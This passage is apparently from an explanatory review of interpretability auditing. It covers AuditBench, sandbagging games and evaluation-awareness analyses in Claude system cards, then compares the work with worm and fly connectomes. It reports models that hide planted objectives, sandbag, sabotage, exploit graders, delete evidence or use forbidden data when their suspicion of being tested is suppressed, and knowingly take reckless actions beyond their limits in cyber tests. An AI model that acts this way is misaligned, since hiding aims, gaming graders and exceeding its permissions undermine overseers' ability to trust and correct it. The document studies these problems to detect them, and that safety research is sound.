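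### The audit of a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem, because the auditors had to work out what was wrong with the model. Its hidden aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates answers during training, by exploiting that program's supposed biases. Marks and colleagues planted the aim partly by training the model on made-up documents, then trained it to conceal the aim. Gurnee's team later used the Jacobian lens on a model with the same kind of aim.

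*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach, which was to examine which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that works without access to the internals, in which the model is made to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide its aim when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

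Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributes. People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, and some auditors are more skilled than others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent suspected from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed this.

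A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were critical to success. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

Training data helps an auditor greatly when it contains documents about what the model is hiding. But outside auditors rarely have access to it, and a fault might not be so obvious in the data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested auditing agents without access to the training data. Agents that read written descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of its behaviour more often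 than agents with the comparison tools. They could succeed even when the autoencoder had not seen the data that planted the aim either. This is probably the best result for internal tools in this kind of audit, but it concerns one model with one fault.

### Internal tools compared with conversation

AuditBench covers far more cases, with 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The first trained the model on answers with the confession edited out, and the second also penalised the original confessions.

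An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model whichever tools it had. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. Some tools used a helper model to produce varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (per cent) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
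| None | 35.5 | |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0 | +22.5 |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2 | +17.7 |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6 | +16.1 |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5 to 35.0 | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Results from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9 | −4.6 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 | −13.2 |

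Of these tools, only steering works on the model's internals. It did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues tested four other internal tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The two best were steering with a direction derived from confessions, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

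How much the five internal tools helped on average depended on the training:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confessions | Average change from internal tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited answers only | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Edited answers only | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 |

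A tool can lower the success rate by taking up time the agent would have spent on better questions. The agent may also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection, so these figures could underestimate how useful the internal tools are.

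In some cases, internal tools helped a lot. Using ordinary chat, the agent uncovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It did so in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, although it reached 15 with two of the conversational tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it had been trained in.

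*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking for models trained to keep a secret, such as a word they are allowed to hint at but not reveal. Auditors who saw tokens or features read from the activations did better than those who saw only the model's prompts and answers, but auditors who used the best prompting attacks did better still. When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

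AuditBench does not measure false alarms, since every model has a planted fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed harmless models with ones that hid their abilities. Auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could retrain them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This problem was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

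### Traces left by the planting

Training a model on a narrow topic can leave marks that have little to do with the fault itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) demonstrates this in 33 models with planted behaviours. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

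$$\bar{\delta}_j = \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[h_j^{\text{trained}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right].$$

This average difference should be close to zero if the training affected only relevant text, but it often revealed the topic of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model write about baking in response to unrelated requests. An agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

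The researchers suspect that overfitting caused the trace, because every training example concerned the same topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. This seemed to be a simple way to make planted faults more realistic, but it was less dependable in later tests.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily tools found a quirk should then come mainly from the training method.

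Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8 per cent when the team had worked the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. It was 16.3 per cent in models that had picked up the quirk by imitating the output of another quirky model. Mixing in unrelated data made little difference in four of eight comparisons, lowered the success rate in two and raised it in two.

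These models had about a billion weights, and their quirks were much simpler than a hidden aim. Even so, the same behaviour can evidently be easy or hard to read depending on how a model learned it. The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted. Many released models have no comparable version that lacks only the fault.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

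*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for examining model internals on quirks that had not been trained in on purpose. For example, when asked to explain a short program, Google's Gemma 3 27B usually misstated the range of random numbers the program could produce. Two of the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could produce numbers higher than "max". When the researchers renamed these inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

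The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Opus saw the conversation and, in some versions of the test, could also consult activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and several of the other researchers had helped develop natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

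The tools usually detected the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. A planted secret is easier to spot because it often appears in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was visible in the prompt, and the difficulty was recognising that it mattered.

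This is good evidence that success on planted faults doesn't carry over to every kind of natural behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hidden aims, because an aim that arose during training might, like a planted fault, bring out-of-place concepts into the activations. The test also excluded patching and steering, because intervening on the model would be nearly the same as running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

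Auditors could still use internal tools to get ideas to check by other means, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools have helped much in this way so far. They examined four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### What planted faults can still establish

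A planted fault may be more useful for exposing a weak method than for proving a good one. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to follow hidden decision rules, argues that a method that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to solve a harder real audit. This is reasonable if the planted fault is easier to find than a real one, but it isn't always. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to hide its abilities may be harder to catch than one that started hiding them by accident, because the second might reason about its strategy in writing, where a monitor could read it.

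Karvonen and colleagues give another reason for tests with known answers. Developers most want tools that examine a model's internals for questions they can't check any other way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour. A tool's record on similar questions with known answers is then one of the few ways to judge how far to trust it.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend making the tests more varied by planting each fault by several methods and in several base models. They also recommend matching how strongly the models display the fault, and including models that learned it by imitation, which are easy to make and hard to interpret. MacDiarmid and colleagues want to find training conditions in which deception develops without anyone teaching it, so that researchers can study a natural case safely in the laboratory.

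## Internal evidence in safety assessments of released models

Before a company releases a model, nobody knows whether it has a hidden fault or what the fault might be. There is no planted answer to check against, so internal analysis can at best make one explanation of the model's behaviour more likely than another. Anthropic has published such analyses since it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, in system cards, which are companies' reports on how they tested a new model. The *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 includes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believed was the first for any leading language model.

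The audit focused on evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models in scenarios that tempted it to do harm, but it often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. Evaluators could discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicion.

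### A suspicion that grew during training

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved during post-training, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder worked about as well on other saved versions, then used it to compare an early version with the final model. For each set of prompts, they averaged every feature's activation over all tokens and ranked the features by how much the average had risen in the final model.

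In the tests for harmful behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" came first in two of the four tests. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and on ordinary chat questions the biggest changes were in features for conversation layout. In one test, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so those results could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

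Nobody had to guess in advance what training had changed, which defenders of dictionaries say is the method's advantage. Some results of the comparison were also reassuring. A feature for harmful, "mystical" AI characters had weakened, as had one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out among those that had strengthened, though Anthropic doesn't treat that as conclusive.

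The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic therefore thinks the model could probably recognise tests from early in post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. Training may have encouraged it, since one set of test scenarios closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training.

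A second method compared the scores that two models give to each possible next token, and exaggerated the difference:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}).$$

If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, then with $\alpha = 1$ it scores 4. When the researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the resulting model said more often that a scenario was a test, and often said so earlier in its answer. In one scenario it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 itself had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can lean towards that conclusion without stating it.

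### Suppressing the suspicion

To test whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent it. Ten were dictionary features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

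| Test | Runs that mention a test, normal model | Harmful actions, normal model | Harmful actions, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80 per cent | 0 | 8 to 9 per cent |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100 per cent | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10 per cent | 0 | 0 |

In the artificial temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. Only some of these suppressions led to harmful actions, mostly in 1 to 5 per cent of runs.

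Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered it along ten random dictionary features. This reduced mentions of tests less than the original steering did, and it never led to a harmful action. The random features are a good control for the ten chosen features, which were steered at the same strength, but a weaker one for the four directions from paired prompts, whose strength the researchers had not matched.

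In one scenario, the model plays a company's assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, but the assistant can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete it and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. A suspicion of being tested may have contributed to the normal refusals, even though the model never expressed it. However, the steered model also didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave in these scenarios, so the steering may simply have made it think less carefully.

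Anthropic also can't rule out that some of the directions combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, though the prompts in the pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. This concern seems to apply especially to the feature for "fake or suspicious content", because it also makes the word "fraud" more likely. A model that is less alert to fraud might go along with a dishonest plan whether or not it believes the plan is real.

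The researchers repeated the suppression with weaker steering in longer conversations, using 50 scenarios in which an AI auditor set up the situation and reacted to what the model did. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy. Suppressing either this feature or the direction for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were well beyond those of suppressing random features. In these conversations, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with the scenario, and did not pursue harmful aims of its own.

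### How much the suppression explained

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Its main evidence was that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, the model still did no worse than the older Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11 per cent of the artificial temptations and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios.

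The second comparison is convincing, but the first isn't, because 9 and 11 per cent are too close to tell apart with only 100 prompts. The researchers also didn't suppress the suspicion in Sonnet 4, although they expect other Claude models to be sensitive to it. If doing so would have made Sonnet 4 worse too, the comparison understates how much Sonnet 4.5 had improved.

Suppressing the directions affected an early version of Sonnet 4.5 more than the final one. Suppressing almost any of them stopped the early version from mentioning tests, and it sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4 on the artificial temptations. Since the final version was less affected, it had probably also improved in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

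The researchers then checked whether the features predicted the model's behavior when nobody interfered with them. They ran the early version ten times on each of the 100 temptations. In the runs where it did not mention a test, the activations of four of the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would behave well. The features therefore explain little of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another.

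The 8 to 9 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would do harm in real use, because the scenarios were far more tempting than ordinary work. The figure could also be too low, if the model represents its suspicion in other directions as well, or too high, if the steering damaged its judgement. The audit still showed that the model scored zero on these tests partly because it suspected it was being tested, as Gurnee's team later found for the same model in the blackmail scenario.

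The finding changed how Anthropic explained the model's good behaviour, but the company still considered Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release. It also recommended more realistic tests, since even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in a contrived scenario doesn't show what it will do in a real one.

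### Concealment and grading in the 2026 models

Anthropic has continued the practice in its 2026 system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used it to examine episodes of worrying behaviour. The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so, and tested whether suppressing this awareness changed its behaviour, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

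Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally worked around restrictions, and their written reasoning didn't always make clear whether they knew they were doing something wrong. During these episodes, features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models knew their actions were deceptive. In June, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The internal analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping.

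Here the behaviour was already known, and the internal evidence helped to explain it. The explanation matters because clearer instructions might correct an innocent mistake, but a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy. However, as Templeton and colleagues warned about the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an active feature for concealment doesn't prove that the model intends to hide anything. Researchers could test this by changing the feature and checking whether the action changes.

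The Mythos 5 assessment also covered whether the model thinks about being graded during training, since it might then learn to please the grader instead of doing the task well. According to Digital Applied (2026), in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. In 6 per cent, the model actively exploited that awareness. It almost never mentioned the awareness, so a review of its written reasoning would have missed nearly all of these cases. The awareness seemed to affect how the model presented its work, but not the code itself. For example, the model added hedges and stressed its own transparency.

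This is probably the clearest case in the 2026 cards where tools that examine a model's internals found something that its text did not reveal. The reliability of the 24 per cent figure depends on how often the tools report such awareness when there is none. For example, if they did so in 10 per cent of episodes without awareness and never missed a real case, the true share would be about 16 per cent.

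Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, also released in June, largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. A model could represent this difference without concluding that it is being tested, because tests differ from real conversations in many ways, such as tidier formatting and invented company names.

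### A score for every transcript

By November 2026, Anthropic had made measuring evaluation awareness routine. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. In the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

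These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026). Cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure evaluation awareness, but objects that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the other results.

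Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds bad behaviour in 10, and the model's suspicion shaped its choices in 430. If the suspicion never prevented bad behaviour, the true rate is still 1 per cent. If it prevented bad behaviour in a tenth of those 430 transcripts, another 43 would have shown bad behaviour without it, and the rate would be 5.3 per cent. The suspicion could also increase bad behaviour, if a model takes more risks when it believes that its situation is not real.

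The new score covers far more transcripts than the 2025 Sonnet 4.5 experiments did, but it is weaker evidence of cause. In those experiments, researchers changed the activations and measured the effect. A judge instead infers from a transcript that a readout is connected to a choice, and even a plausible inference may be wrong. Repeating the suppression on a sample of the transcripts that scored 6 or more would show how often removing the suspicion changes the choice.

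### Evidence that outsiders can check

OpenAI and Google also publish system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of their cards with Anthropic's, but does not evaluate the models directly. OpenAI and Google have both studied the internals of their own models, but OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's detectors for harmful requests were research on methods. Neither team presented its results as an assessment of whether a particular model was safe to release.

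Outsiders can repeat a behavioural test on any released model they can use, but they need special access from Anthropic to repeat the internal experiments on Sonnet 4.5, as they do for the rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The argument that the risk is low

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which combine the evidence about its models into an overall judgement. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into separate claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Another, which rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

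Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

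Internal analysis bears mainly on whether a model is misaligned, so a safety judgement based on a model's limited capabilities depends little on it. Such a judgement will have to change as models become more capable, unless the evidence about alignment improves. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not run tests on the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

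So far, the official level of risk has changed more because of models' behaviour than because of internal evidence. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Two months later, the level for Mythos 5.2 was still "low", although the share of transcripts shaped by evaluation awareness had risen from 35 to 43 per cent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that level but complains that Anthropic bases such judgements on "vibes", gathering a lot of data and then deciding informally whether the model has crossed a threshold.

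Better internal evidence might help to settle a dispute that arose from one of the incidents. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested.

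## The comparison with anatomy, tested on a worm and a microchip

The dispute over why newer Claude models behave better is about causes inside the models. The hope of finding such causes by taking a system apart comes largely from biology, and researchers often describe their work on neural networks as a kind of anatomy, neuroscience or medicine. Biologists now have wiring diagrams for a worm and a fly, and have learned a good deal from them about what a list of parts can explain. Two neuroscientists also tried their field's methods on a computer chip whose workings engineers already knew.

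### Cells, organs and brain scans

Chris Olah has compared looking inside a network to looking through an early microscope. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he likens researchers to the first anatomists, who found a lot of structure before they had any theory to organise it. He once thought the link between artificial networks and brains was superficial, but changed his mind because his team kept finding things that neuroscientists had already discovered. He asks readers to take these analogies with "a big grain of salt".

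In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) recalls introducing circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning". He writes that most early circuits work looked at "tiny little veins", and he wonders whether networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. The answer matters because Gemma 3's largest version needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, and nobody can follow that many without some larger structure to group them.

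A comparison with astronomy is less hopeful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah describes sparse autoencoders as a telescope that reveals only the brightest stars. Claude contained information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but a dictionary of 13 million features had features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. Most features may be so rare that researchers can never observe them directly, whereas an anatomist can in principle reach every part of a body.

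Lindsey and colleagues put the word "biology" in the title of their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amodei explains that the word fits because developers grow a model more than they build it, much as a gardener chooses the soil and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a drug is working. He would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

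These comparisons mix three kinds of knowledge. Anatomy covers which parts exist and how they connect, physiology covers what the parts do in operation, and pathology covers what a fault looks like. In a neural network, the weights are the connections, while recorded activations and interventions such as patching provide evidence about physiology. Pathology requires confirmed cases. Doctors can read an MRI scan because earlier doctors matched such scans to diseases they had confirmed in other ways. Researchers have confirmed cases of faults they planted themselves, but almost none of hidden aims that arose on their own. The MRI comparison therefore implies much more than the anatomical one.

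### A wiring diagram for a worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and by 1986 biologists had traced most of the connections between them in electron microscope images. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) point out in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that this map, or connectome, still had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. They thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be enough.

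Biologists have used the map to work out how some circuits turn sensations into movements and to predict what particular neurons do. For example, it shows many connections from the neuron AVE to the neuron AVA, both of which play a part in crawling backwards. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that AVA responded when AVE was activated.

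However, the map doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. Randi and colleagues therefore measured the signals directly. They bred worms whose neurons fired in response to light and glowed more brightly when active, then activated one neuron at a time and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

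They compared these measurements with a simulation based on the connectome, which allowed for indirect routes as well as direct ones. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. But the simulation was poor at predicting the size of the responses across all pairs. The team scored it with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the measurements. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average would have been better.

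Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of the connections explained only part of the mismatch. When the team fitted both to the measurements without adding any connections, the agreement improved but remained poor. Some signals did not travel along the wiring. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, where they reach any neuron with a matching receptor. Because a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that had trouble releasing neuropeptides, the responses were weaker or absent.

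Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through this wireless signalling, and they probably missed others. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) published a separate map of the signalling that same month, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*.

The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But the worms were held still during the recordings, and the modified strain normally crawls at a fifth of the usual speed or less, so its signals may not be typical. The simulation's assumptions could also explain some of the mismatch, but not all of it, because many directly connected neurons showed no response to each other in the recordings.

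More recent models of the worm start from recordings as well as wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control crawling, stimulates them one at a time and compares the results with the map Randi's team measured.

Researchers who study neural networks start with much more information than the worm's biologists had. As Olah points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), they have the strength and sign of every connection as well as the wiring. Neural networks also have no wireless signals that a wiring diagram would miss. But attention patterns change with every text, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which routes matter for a given sentence. Researchers have to run the model to find out, as the worm's biologists had to stimulate its neurons.

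### Simulated flies

In 2024, an international consortium published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of it into a very simple simulation. When neuron $i$ fires, it changes the voltage of neuron $j$ by

$$\Delta v_j = s_i\, n_{ij}\, W,$$

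where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses (contact points) from $i$ to $j$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the neuron's predicted chemical signal is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The voltage gradually leaks away unless it reaches a threshold, in which case neuron $j$ fires too. The team took everything from the map or earlier experiments except $W$, the effect of a single synapse.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

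They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the simulation and in live flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did four of the other 95. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most types have no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. It is more informative that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm.

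One neuron type that the simulation missed seems to work by inhibiting a neuron that itself inhibits feeding. In a live brain, this could lift the inhibition on feeding. But simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one changes nothing. Another missed type probably depends on neuropeptides, which the simulation leaves out. When the team blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those neurons, the flies behaved as if the neurons had been silenced. So the fly's map shares at least one gap with the worm's.

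Maps and simulations have both grown since. The Janelia research campus in Virginia, with Google and other partners, has mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026). According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map includes about 166,000 neurons and lets researchers compare the male brain directly with the female brain.

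In November 2026, Janelia researchers presented a simulation that connects a map of a fly's neural wiring to a virtual body, as Xu (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"). They linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, activity in the neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord resembled recordings from live flies. Activating those neurons as the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

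Realistic walking alone would have been weak evidence. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and the team learned nothing about either animal from the model. The trained translator could make up for the wrong brain. The Janelia team's comparison with neural recordings and the shuffling test in Shiu's study are therefore more convincing than the walking.

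The same caution applies to online videos that seemed to show fly brains playing computer games, which spread after the map of the male fly came out. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single track and hardly used its visual input.

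### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Nobody fully knows how a fly's brain works, so it is hard to judge how much a method for studying it has missed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which are tiny switches. Their simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has on a brain.

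Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance by adding two numbers) and stores the result. The circuit that does the addition consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. To imitate a brain injury, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still started, meaning it drew its first picture.

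| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

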